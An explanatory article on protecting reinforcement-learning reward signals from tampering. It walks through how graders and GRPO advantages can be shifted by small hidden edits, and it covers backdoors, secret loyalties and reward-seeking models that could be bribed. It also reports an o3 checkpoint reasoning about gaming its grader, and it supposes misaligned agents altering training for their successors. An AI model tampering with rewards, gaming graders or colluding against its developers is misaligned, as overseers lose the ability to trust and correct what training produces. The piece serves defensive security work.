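# Protecting reward signals and training pipelines against tampering

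## How a reward is produced and how it changes a model

Developers usually train large language models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant, or into an agent that writes software and carries out long tasks. Much of post-training now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and some mechanism assigns the attempt a number, called the reward signal. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm has little other information about what the developer wants, so a small hidden change to the scoring can redirect a whole training run. Editing one line of a scoring program may be enough, and the training software will keep running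 as before, optimising just as efficiently toward the new target.

A reward used to train one personality can change a model's behaviour in other modes, as happened by accident at OpenAI. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal happened to favour creature metaphors. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI removed the signal, but its *Where the goblins came from* reports that GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and that employees who tested the new model noticed the creatures at once. This change was unintended and easy to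 see, but someone who altered a reward on purpose would presumably choose a change that was harder to spot.

Such a case is a failure of integrity, which in information security means that data, code or weights have not changed without authorisation. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read or copy them. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality but not integrity, while an employee who secretly edits a scoring program breaches integrity and can do so without stealing anything. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that integrity has had the least attention of the properties that security specialists try to protect. Companies have a financial reason to protect availability, because outages lose them revenue, and a detailed framework already exists for defending against weight theft, but Banerjee and Aarne find no equivalent for integrity.

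Tampering is an unauthorised or concealed change to anything that determines the reward or the resulting weights. A senior researcher who is permitted to edit the scoring instructions still tampers if she hides what her edit does. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses "reward tampering" more narrowly, to mean an AI agent's own inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. This excludes gaming, where the agent collects unintended reward from a scoring rule that remains as its designers left it. The paper also separates interference with the scoring rule from interference with the information that reaches it. That distinction is useful whether a person or an AI does the tampering, because an intact rule applied to false inputs gives a false score.

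### The task and the attempt

A training step begins with a batch of tasks. Each task has a prompt and whatever the developer needs to score the result, such as a reference answer or a set of software tests. It may also have an environment, which is the software in which the model acts. A school mathematics problem needs almost no environment, while a programming task may need a container with files, a command line and installed packages.

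*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method. The paper's training set held around 144,000 math questions. For each question in a batch, the current model generated 64 separate answers of up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each complete attempt is called a rollout. For an agent, the rollout also includes its commands and the environment's responses.

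Tasks often come from outside the organisation that trains on them. The open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025) learned from mathematics and programming prompts that several other groups, including the chip maker NVIDIA, had assembled. The reference answers for such tasks contain ordinary mistakes, and a deliberately false answer could go unnoticed among them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, reports that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems.

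The settings for generating rollouts also affect the reward. If an answer exceeds the length limit, the software cuts it off, and the developer must decide whether to count it as a failure. Gupta and Joshi note that penalising such answers adds noise to the reward. Whoever sets the limit can therefore influence the scores without changing how answers are scored.

### Three kinds of grader

A grader is anything that assigns a score in training. Developers use three kinds, and they make each in a different way.

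A reward model is itself a neural network, which the developer trains to predict which answers people prefer. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built theirs as follows. A language model wrote four continuations of the same text, and labellers from the contractor Scale AI picked the best. The researchers then took a copy of the language model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it so that the chosen continuation received the highest number. They needed 5,000 such choices for a matter of style and 60,000 for summarisation. With two answers in place of four, their formula reduces to the standard pairwise preference loss:

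loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the labeller preferred, y⁻ is the other answer, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by raising the preferred answer's score relative to the other answer's.

Under this formula, a false label can affect the reward model more than a correct one. Suppose the model already scores the better answer one point above the worse. With a correct label, the loss is about 0.31 and the pressure to widen the gap is proportional to 0.27. If somebody swaps the label, the loss rises to 1.31 and the pressure, now in the wrong direction, is proportional to 0.73. The false label's pressure is about 2.7 times as strong because pressure grows with the size of the model's apparent mistake. A false label would also be hard to spot,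 because labellers often disagree. On four-way comparisons, Ziegler and his co-authors agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, and they agreed with the Scale labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on one summarisation task. When they collected labels during training, they often detected a decline in label quality only after the run had finished.

Some developers don't use a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a method that trains the language model on the preference labels instead. This leaves one fewer component to tamper with, but each label then affects the language model's weights directly.

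For open-ended work such as medical or legal advice, a developer can instead have a language model score each answer against a rubric, a list of written criteria. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, describe a common arrangement. The grader returns 1 if an answer meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, each criterion has a positive or negative weight, and the reward is

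r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights).

Suppose a medical rubric gives +5 for advising urgent care, +3 for asking about current medication and −4 for making up a dosage. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available, so an answer that advises urgent care and makes up a dosage earns (5 − 4)/8, or about 0.13. Deleting the minus sign in front of the 4 raises the same answer's score to 9/12, or 0.75. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which scores fell from 23.4 to 2.9 when the experimenters negated the meaning of the rubrics. Rubrics that were merely incomplete did much less harm.

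The model that applies a rubric can be trained for grading or taken off the shelf. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) describes a dedicated grader with 8 billion parameters that learned its judgements from a model four times as large and marks every criterion "met" or "not met" in a single pass. Developers who use an off-the-shelf model have a financial incentive to choose a small one. Plesner and colleagues estimate that grading a fixed sample of medical tasks costs 45 cents per thousand tasks with the open model Gemma 4 26B and about 133 dollars with Claude Opus 4.6, which they used as a reference judge.

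The results also suggest that some grader swaps would be hard to detect. A student model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.45 on the medical test after training with the cheap Gemma grader, and 0.46 with the much costlier Grok 4.20, so an unannounced swap of one for the other would barely change the final score. A swap to a very weak grader would probably be easier to notice, because training with one such grader left a smaller student scoring well below where it had started.

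The third kind of grader is an ordinary program. The Olmo 3 team checked mathematics answers with SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, and checked code by running it against test cases. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives a minimal code grader that saves the model's code and the tests in a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail or time out. The textbook warns that production use needs a hardened sandbox (a sealed-off space for running untrusted code), resource limits, network isolation and a security review. One reason is that the model's code runs in the same folder as the tests used to grade it, which gives an agent a chance to attack its own scorer.

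Programs are consistent when their code and settings are fixed, and they seem the most objective of the three, but changing the settings can greatly change their results. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers, each a rewriting of the reference in an equivalent form. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. So a person can change what counts as correct by editing the settings, without touching the checker's code, the questions or the reference answers, and the edit will look like routine maintenance.

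Any grader's scores also depend on the input it receives. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, generally keeps a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) away from the reward, since training on that text could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that left the graders unchanged but exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function for Claude Mythos. The error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time.

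### From several scores to one

A single rollout may collect several scores: one for correctness, one for style, perhaps a penalty for length. The update needs one number, so the developer adds them up with weights. Ziegler and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The fraction compares the probability of the answer y under the model in training, π, with its probability under the original model, ρ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the fraction's logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the penalty is usually called the KL penalty. It keeps the model's output recognisable as language while training increases the reward.

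This step takes little code but has a large effect on the model. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a training run in which a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that kind of text, and its language remained fluent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

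Rewards may also have to be sent between machines. Kim, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, ran the model in training and the grading model on separate machines and sent the grader's verdicts through a third-party software library. In such a set-up, a correct verdict can change on the way.

### From a score to an advantage

A raw score does not yet determine how the weights change. If every attempt at an easy question earns 1, a score of 1 carries no lesson. GRPO therefore compares each rollout with the others that answered the same question. For rollout i with score rᵢ, the group-relative advantage is

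Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group ) / ( standard deviation of the group ).

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the magnitude of the advantage determines how strongly.

Suppose four rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If someone changes the second score to 1, the mean rises to 0.75, the standard deviation falls to about 0.43, and the advantages become about +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 and +0.58. The update now reinforces the failed second rollout, as the tamperer intended, but the false score also changes the advantages of the other three. The two real successes lose about 42% of their weight, and the push against the remaining failure grows by 73%. If the tamperer also changes the third score to 1, all four scores are equal, every advantage is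 zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

These figures use the population form of the standard deviation, which divides by the number of rollouts, but some implementations use the sample form, which divides by one less. With the sample form, the false score changes the advantages from ±0.87 to +0.5 for each apparent success and −1.5 for the failure. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention, and its formula sets a small minimum for the denominator to prevent division by zero. The Olmo 3 team dropped the standard deviation, so ±0.5 becomes +0.25 and −0.75. In each version, one false score changes all four advantages.

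Adding the same amount to every score in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged, so a tamperer gains nothing by inflating every score in the same way. To affect training, a tamperer has to change the differences between scores for the same question, for example by adding a small bonus to rollouts with a particular trait. Multiplying every score by a negative number reverses every advantage exactly, so a lost minus sign would train the model toward the behavior the scores were meant to discourage.

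A false score also has the most effect where genuine success is rarest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that when nearly all answers to a question are right, or nearly all wrong, the standard deviation of the scores is small and the advantages become large. For example, if a question is too hard for the model and all 64 rollouts (the group size in DeepSeekMath) fail under pass-or-fail scoring, the group has no effect. If one of those failures is falsely scored as a pass, that rollout receives an advantage of about +7.9 and each of the others gets −0.13. Without division by the standard deviation, the false pass would receive an advantage of +0.98, so Olmo 3's simplification happens to remove most of this effect.

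### From an advantage to new weights

In the basic form of GRPO, every token of a rollout inherits the rollout's advantage. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase, for each token, the quantity

min( q·A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) − β·KL

where q is the token's probability under the model in its current state divided by its probability under the copy that wrote the rollout. The clip function holds q within a narrow band around 1, so that the model gains nothing further by moving outside it in one round. The second term is the KL penalty again, which GRPO applies at this stage and not inside the reward.

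Both devices somewhat slow the damage from bad scores by limiting how far the model moves, but they don't correct the direction. In the DeepSeekMath experiment, the model took a single update after each round of rollouts, when q equals 1 and the clip has no effect. In the iterative variant of the method, the developer resets the reference copy to the current model at the start of each round, so anything the model has learned from false scores becomes part of the baseline. This variant also retrains the reward model on answers from the current model, which is a second way for an early distortion to persist.

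How many false scores does it take? For errors that fall at random, a great many. If a grader passes a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong answers and fails a fraction ρ⁻ of right ones, independently of anything in the answer, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

When both rates are 20%, 60% of the signal remains. The model learns nothing at J = 0 and learns the reverse when J is negative. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed at 30%. Under a fixed training budget, random errors both delay learning and lower the final result.

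Errors that follow a pattern are far more dangerous, since the model can learn to produce whatever triggers them. In one of the 58 studies, Egashira and colleagues trained models on small arithmetic tasks with a grader that gave credit to any answer containing the word "python". The share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A similar bonus for opening with "Certainly" did less damage, leaving accuracy at 64.3%, and a trigger that worked half the time had no such effect. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger earned and how often the model already produced it before training. Reinforcement learning amplifies behaviour that appears in rollouts, so a corrupted grader can't use this method to teach a behaviour that never appears. A tamperer who also controls the training examples can get round this limit by using them to teach the behaviour first.

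The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and several central results rest on a single run. The experiments also studied faulty graders rather than deliberate tampering. Still, someone who deliberately alters scores can choose the pattern of errors and would have little reason to make them random.

The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that point in training. Banerjee and Aarne consider crude interference at this stage relatively easy to detect. Random changes to the weights sharply increase the model's error relative to earlier checkpoints, and weights set to zero are visible on inspection. They worry more that an attacker could train a poisoned model elsewhere and substitute it for the legitimate one. To detect such a swap, they recommend checksums, short digests computed from the file that change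 if the file changes. Checksums don't detect a false reward, because the checkpoint still contains exactly the weights that training produced and the digest matches.

### Where a change can enter

Gupta and Joshi identify four places where scoring errors enter the loop: the reference answers; how the answer is extracted and the checker is configured; the checker, tests or judge itself; and any access that lets the model alter its scorer or surroundings. Deliberate changes can also be made at all four places and at several later points. The table lists roles whose ordinary work requires write access, though actual permissions vary among developers.

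| Step | What someone can alter | Who normally has write access | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and environment | Prompts, reference answers, test files, the mix of tasks | Researchers, outside dataset suppliers, AI coding agents | Weak: a false answer resembles an honest mistake |
| Rollout | Length limits, sampling settings, which attempts reach the grader | Researchers, infrastructure engineers, AI coding agents | Settings appear in configuration files; missing attempts show only in a count |
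| Preference labels | The choice of better answer, the instructions to labellers | Labelling vendors, researchers | Very weak: honest labellers often disagree |
| Reward model | Its training data, its weights, the version in use | Researchers, infrastructure engineers | A swapped file has a different digest; false labels leave no such mark |
| Rubric grader | Criteria, weights, grading prompt, underlying model | Researchers, rubric-writing vendors, AI coding agents, any outside host of the model | Text edits are legible if someone keeps old versions; a change at the host may leave nothing |
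| Program grader | Tests, time limits, answer extraction, tolerances | Researchers, infrastructure engineers, AI coding agents | A code change that can pass for routine repair |
| Combination of scores | Weights, signs, bonuses, penalties | Researchers, AI coding agents | A short code change; the reward curve may shift |
| Transfer between machines | The number in transit | Infrastructure engineers | None, unless both ends keep records |
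| Comparison within the group | Group membership, filters, the advantage formula | Researchers, infrastructure engineers, AI coding agents | A code change; the log of raw scores stays correct |
| Weight update | Learning rate, clip range, KL strength, update code | Researchers, infrastructure engineers, AI coding agents | Large changes show in training curves; small ones may not |
| Checkpoint | Individual weights or the whole file | Infrastructure engineers, others with storage access | Strong for crude edits; a swap shows if someone recorded the digest |

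Most post-training data comes from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne conclude that poisoning it generally requires inside access. They make an exception for developers who train on user feedback, since outsiders can reward bad answers with a thumbs-up. Among insiders, they single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, and junior researchers and engineers, who work directly on the pipelines, data and weights and attract less notice.

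*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the American research institute RAND, advises developers to give each role only the access to training environments that it needs. This is harder to apply to AI coding agents, which appear in seven of the eleven rows, because an agent that writes research code is useful at nearly every step. Banerjee and Aarne cite the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, who reported that AI had written all of his code contributions in December 2025. If a researcher lets such an agent work under her account, the records will show her name on any change it makes to a grader, whether or not she read the change.

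## What someone gains by controlling the reward

Someone who controls a model's reward can influence the model by two routes. The training route is to alter scores while the model is learning, which gives it a lasting disposition that serves that person, such as a bias toward their company. This works whether or not the model cares about reward, because the algorithm adjusts the weights either way. The incentive route leaves the weights alone and requires a model that has already learned to pursue reward for its own sake. The person can direct such a model by rewarding the behaviour they want, or by promising to do so in a way the model believes. When researchers write that a model "seeks" or "wants" reward, they mean that its behaviour changes with its information about what earns reward, which doesn't require that it feels anything.

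### Training a disposition into the model

Banerjee and Aarne describe three dispositions that an attacker might train into a model. A systematic political bias is the easiest to find, because it shows whenever an evaluator asks about politics. A backdoor can stay dormant through every test that lacks its trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider a secret loyalty the most severe long-term threat, because a secretly loyal model would look for ways to help the attacker across many situations and could hide what it was doing.

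A tamperer could produce any of these by altering rewards, though some more easily than others. To create a bias, she could add a small bonus to answers that favour her company. To create a backdoor, she could add the bonus only on prompts that contain a trigger and leave all other scores correct. If such prompts were rare, the average score would barely move. A loyalty would take more work, because she would have to reward choices that helped the same actor across many unrelated tasks. The model would also have to make some of those choices on its own before the scores could reinforce them.

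*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon et al., May 2026) defines the term more exactly. A model has a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this to operators, auditors, users or other affected people. The paper calls that actor the principal, who might be a state, a company or a single executive. Because the definition requires intent, it excludes some cases that look similar. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, Grok had no secret loyalty in this sense, though its users faced much the same problem.

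The agenda classifies loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty operates. At the narrow end, the model responds only to a password or similar trigger, and at the broad end it looks for a chance to help its principal in every interaction. Action-space breadth is the range of things the model may then do, from one fixed act, such as inserting a specific vulnerability into code, to whatever it judges most useful. An ordinary backdoor is narrow on both. A model that waits for a password and then uses its own judgement is narrow in activation and broad in action. A loyalty that is broad on both would be the hardest to investigate, because it has no trigger to search for and no fixed behaviour to recognise.

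Experiments so far have tested only fairly narrow loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger, who also co-wrote the agenda, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors who could see only the models' outputs mostly failed to distinguish these models from clean ones, and asking a model outright never revealed its loyalty. Detection improved once the auditors knew the principal, but it remained low. Inspecting the training data, however, reliably identified the poisoned samples. Inspection would find less evidence if someone had tampered with the scores instead, because every task and answer might look normal.

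It is unclear how much training an attacker would need to give a model a broad loyalty. A large model already contains information about who governs a given state, what they want and how a secret sympathiser would behave, so the attacker may have little to add. But a stable disposition to pursue someone's interests in unfamiliar situations is much more complex than a link between a password and a response, and researchers have not yet measured how much training each requires.

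### Directing a model that already seeks reward

The incentive route depends on four premises:

1. Training has given the model a general tendency to pursue high reward.
2. The model can tell who controls the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to suit them.
3. The reward it wants costs little to provide.
4. The tendency still guides the model in deployment.

If all four hold, anyone who can deliver reward, or credibly promise it, can direct the model without changing its weights. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* makes a version of this argument for a wider family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. Its author calls the analysis speculative.

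The best evidence for a general tendency to pursue reward comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A model can earn high scores through honest work or rote cheating without seeking reward, so the paper measures how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader. The researchers trained on synthetic documents to instil a belief about the grader's preferences, did the same with the opposite belief, and compared the resulting behaviour. Suppose a model comments its code 80% of the time when it believes graders like comments and 30% when it believes they dislike them. The 50-percentage-point gap measures its reward-seeking on that task. A model that ignored graders would show a gap near zero.

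The researchers applied the method to successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 and to its open model gpt-oss-120b. Without safety training, models that had been through reinforcement learning tended to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. Reward-seeking rose on some coding and alignment tasks over o3's training run, and it also rose in versions of gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained to exploit faulty scoring. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but weaker evidence about released assistants, which normally also receive safety training.

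Models may also learn other motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural outcome of training because it is a simple goal that works across nearly all training tasks, but it also names two alternatives that could score just as well. A schemer pursues reward in training only as a means to something later, such as power after deployment. A kludge is a collection of narrower motives that together produce high scores. Both would be hard to bribe. A tamperer has nothing to offer a kludge's rote habit of writing special cases for faulty tests, and a schemer would cooperate only if the tamperer's plans suited its own.

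A model could also score well because it tries to do what its developer intends. Developers can encourage this with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training to exploit the scoring, so that it is still following instructions when it does. Redwood's author thinks reward-seeking is more likely than scheming, partly because a schemer needs extra reasoning that training never exercises, but regards neither as certain. The author expects much of the risk to come from models that only partly seek reward and are otherwise benign.

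The models in these experiments also evidently distinguished the grader, which controlled the reward, from the user, since they tended to side with the grader when the two had conflicting preferences. In one example, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number while a block of metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the checkpoint reasoned explicitly about gaming the grader. The researchers chose this example by hand, so it is little evidence of how often this happens. But the checkpoint learned about the grader from text in its input, and anyone able to write to that input could have put a false description there.

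Redwood Research wants models to trust what developers tell them about the reward, at least in one reserved part of the prompt, because a short description could then redirect a reward-seeking model toward useful work. The same trust would help an impostor who could write in that part of the prompt. A model that has seen many tests and broken promises may not believe anyone, and a tamperer would then have to actually deliver reward to influence it.

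Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* explains why giving a model the reward it wants might take almost no resources. Suppose a model wants a high score on its current task. The developer can record the maximum score, and can compute the resulting weight update without applying it to the deployed model. A tamperer with access to the scoring software could do the same. Other wants are much harder to satisfy. A model might want its own weights to carry out the company's most important work, which would give it real influence. A high score also would not satisfy a model that values reward as a step toward long-term power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, is likewise more optimistic about offering AI systems incentives to cooperate when their motives are short-term or easy to satisfy.

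Cheap wants also give the developer a defence, because it can make the better offer. Redwood's author proposes that developers give a model nearly everything it wants that costs little, for as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. By experiment, the developer would look for a payment that the model would give up only for, say, a 99% chance of the best cheap outcome it could get. A model with no other unintended wants should then have no reason to try to take control from the developer as long as

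p < s × c

where p is the model's estimate of its chance of success, s is the 99% figure, and c is its confidence that the developer will keep paying. The same comparison fits an offer from a tamperer, if p is the chance that she pays and accepting means losing the developer's payment. With c at 90%, she would have to seem about 89% reliable. If the model gave the developer only even odds of paying, about 50% would be enough.

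There is little evidence that current models have such wants. Redwood's author offered Claude Opus 4.6 choices of this kind, and it generally denied having preferences. In one of two samples it reluctantly chose a $50 charity donation with a $5 bonus for finishing the task, and in the other it rejected both options. The author is unsure how much to believe the denials, because the summary of the model's reasoning suggested that it regarded reward-seeking as undesirable.

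The fourth premise, that the tendency carries over into deployment, has the least support. If a developer keeps training a model on live use, the model still has reward to pursue. Many deployed models receive no reward, and it is hard to predict what a reward-seeking model would do without it. It might act as if it were still in training, in case it is, or fall back on other tendencies. Redwood's author also considers a less likely possibility, in which a model favours whoever it expects to hold power later, because they could easily reward it for past help. A tamperer would then not need to communicate with the model.

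Some features of reward-seeking would limit what a person who controls the reward could do. A model that cares only about the score for its current task has no direct stake in the success of other copies, and it would report another copy's misconduct if reporting earned reward. If the task is short, the model also has few steps in which to do anything drastic. The person could probably get the model to commit a single harmful act more easily than to take part in a long conspiracy.

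A model that a tamperer captures in this way would serve whoever made the most credible offer of reward, and might later change sides. It has no secret loyalty to her, since nobody trained it to favour her. An auditor who tested for such favouritism would find none unless the test included the offer.

### Who might tamper

Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers on AI integrity and insiders as moderately likely. They expect terrorist groups to manage little beyond crude poisoning of public data, and they think criminals would earn more from ransomware or stolen weights. They don't discuss labelling vendors, so the vendor row below is an inference from the work vendors do.

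| Possible tamperer | Access | Motive | Restraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed intruder | Hacked systems, recruited staff, compromised suppliers | Military advantage, intelligence, sabotage | Risk of exposure, diplomatic costs, retaliation |
| Employee | Direct access to data, graders and training code | Ideology, grievance, foreign recruitment | Prosecution, civil liability, limited individual reach |
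| Executive | Authority to order changes and override security controls | Personal or political power | Weak internal checks; possible exposure by staff |
| Labelling vendor | The labels, rubrics and reference answers it supplies | Payment from a third party, or pressure from a state | Loss of contracts, spot checks, little view of how the developer uses its work |
| Misaligned AI agent | Whatever permissions it holds for coding and research | Preserving its goals in a successor model | Monitoring and narrow permissions; no fear of prosecution |

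The ranking may be different for reward tampering. Tampering generally requires inside access, so a state would usually have to steal an employee's credentials or recruit someone. That makes insiders more important, and the law may restrain them less than one would expect. The US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers an employee who subverts a model using her legitimate access.

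An executive may lack the time or skill to alter a training run herself. Banerjee expects attackers to give the technical work to a developer's own automated AI researcher. An executive who did this would also avoid having to recruit engineers, who might refuse or tell others.

Possible tamperers also differ in how credibly they could promise reward. An executive could order that it be given. An intruder would need lasting access to the scoring system, and a vendor could affect only the scores that depend on its labels. A misaligned agent might leave messages in shared memory promising other copies a reward for their help. Redwood Research considers such a promise credible once the AI systems look capable of taking power, because keeping it would require so little of them.

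### The dispute over severity

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that these attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. One of the main concerns is a model that pursues its hidden goal all the time, without needing a password. If such a model had largely taken over its developer's research, it could tamper with development so that later models had the same loyalty. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* raises the objection that researchers have worried about AI with hidden goals for a decade, and asks what a planted loyalty adds. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML, answers that planted loyalties have specific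 principals, which gives defenders a starting point that accidental misalignment does not.

Banerjee, who co-wrote the agenda with Kwon, developed that answer in May 2026. He expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years but considers them easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. An attacker has to insert the loyalty and keep it in the model. If she inserts it in the ninth month of a year-long run, the remaining three months of legitimate training may remove it, so she also has to train the model to resist correction. However, backdoors in Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiments survived safety training, so later training doesn't always remove them.

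Several of Banerjee's arguments depend on a planted loyalty having a human author. Someone who uses an automated researcher must tell it what to do in fairly plain language, so defenders can search the chat logs of a limited number of people. Defenders can dismiss or prosecute a culprit and train again, whereas an accidental fault may recur in the next run for the same reason. They might also rehearse the attack and learn to recognise the traces it leaves, though Banerjee claims only that this is possible. Since one attacker is unlikely to reach every company, models from different developers could check one another's work.

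These advantages are smaller against the most powerful attackers. Executives can bypass monitoring, and a state can replace an agent it loses. A misaligned AI that tampered on its own initiative would leave no human instructions to find. Banerjee also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of the rest, which would leave no comparable model to check its model against.

Finally, he suggests testing a model for loyalty to each likely principal. He counts about 25 high-priority principals, or between 500 and 2,000 people and organisations if technical insiders are included. Lamerton and Roger's results weaken this argument, because their auditors had limited success even when they knew the principal. The auditors' success with training data is more encouraging for defenders, but it may depend on the method of attack. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment called Phantom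 Transfer, in which poisoned samples got past a language-model judge that had been given an exact description of the attack.

On this evidence, Banerjee is probably right that a planted loyalty gives defenders more signs to look for than accidental misalignment does. But most of those signs are in chat logs, training data and access records, so an outside auditor who sees only the finished model's answers can use few of them.

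### Controls against each route

Restricting who can change graders, scores and labels helps against both routes. A tamperer has more difficulty training a disposition into the model, and her promises of reward are less credible because she can't deliver rewards through a system she can't access. To block the incentive route, the restrictions must stay in place after training and cover anything a deployed model might interpret as an announcement of reward, including reserved parts of the prompt, memory files and messages between agents.

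Accurate grading also makes false scores easier to notice, because ordinary errors are rarer. It should lead to fewer models that respond to bribes, since training on exploitable scoring increased reward-seeking in gpt-oss-120b.

Monitoring a deployed model's actions also works against both loyalties and bribes, since a monitor can block a harmful act whichever one led to it. But the monitor needs protection too. Kwon and colleagues cite research in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier. If the monitor also seeks reward, a bribe that works on the model might work on the monitor as well.

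Other controls address only the training route. Searches for poisoned data, checkpoint digests and tests for loyalty to named principals are all designed to detect changes someone made to the model or its inputs. A tamperer who uses the incentive route may make no such change. The checkpoint can be genuine, the data can be clean, and the model's tendency to seek reward can come from ordinary training.

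The developer then has to work on the model's motives or make a better offer than the tamperer. It could make the better offer by satisfying the model's easily satisfied motives, but this carries a risk. In a simplified example from Redwood Research, 90% of a model's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is ambitious and harmful. Once the developer satisfies the easy part, the ambitious part mostly guides the model's behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests giving the model a relatively safe motive in advance, so that training on faulty scores strengthens that motive and the developer can satisfy it later. A tamperer who learned what the motive was would know what to offer the model.

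Developers could also try to train models to respond only to rewards that the developer administers. That might stop an intruder, but an executive speaks for the developer, so the model would have no basis for rejecting her rewards. She would have less to offer the model if the company's software released a reward only after several people had approved it.

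## Separation of duties and multi-party approval of training changes

Requiring several people to approve a change to the reward is a form of separation of duties, which divides a process so that no person or AI agent can complete a sensitive change alone. The idea comes from accounting, where the clerk who enters an invoice does not also authorise its payment. Software companies usually apply it through multi-party approval, in which a program blocks a change until a set number of authorised people approve it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for changes to training data, updates to the filters that remove poisoned examples, and putting a model into production. Changes to graders need the same protection, since a corrupted grader can do as much damage as poisoned data.

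The best-documented precedent is Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*. Borg runs Google's software across its data centres, and Binary Authorization is a check made whenever someone tries to start a program there. It is meant to stop an employee acting alone, or an intruder with an employee's credentials, from reaching user data. In 2021 Google published a version of its rules for other organisations, called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), and soon donated it to an industry foundation. SLSA's *Source* section, which covers source code, has four levels. The highest requires two trusted people to agree to every change in a protected branch, which is an official line of versions of the code.

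### Dividing the roles

Training a model on preference labels and releasing it involves at least six jobs: collecting the labels, training the reward model, writing the other graders, launching the training runs, evaluating the result and releasing the model. In a small team, one researcher may do most of these in the same week. No one should hold two jobs that together would let them make a harmful change and hide it.

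| Jobs to keep apart | What one person could do with both |
|---|---|
| Writing a grader and approving it | Add a bonus for a chosen trait and sign it off |
| Collecting labels and checking their quality | Supply false labels and report a normal error rate |
| Training the reward model and choosing its test set | Leave out the comparisons that would reveal a bias |
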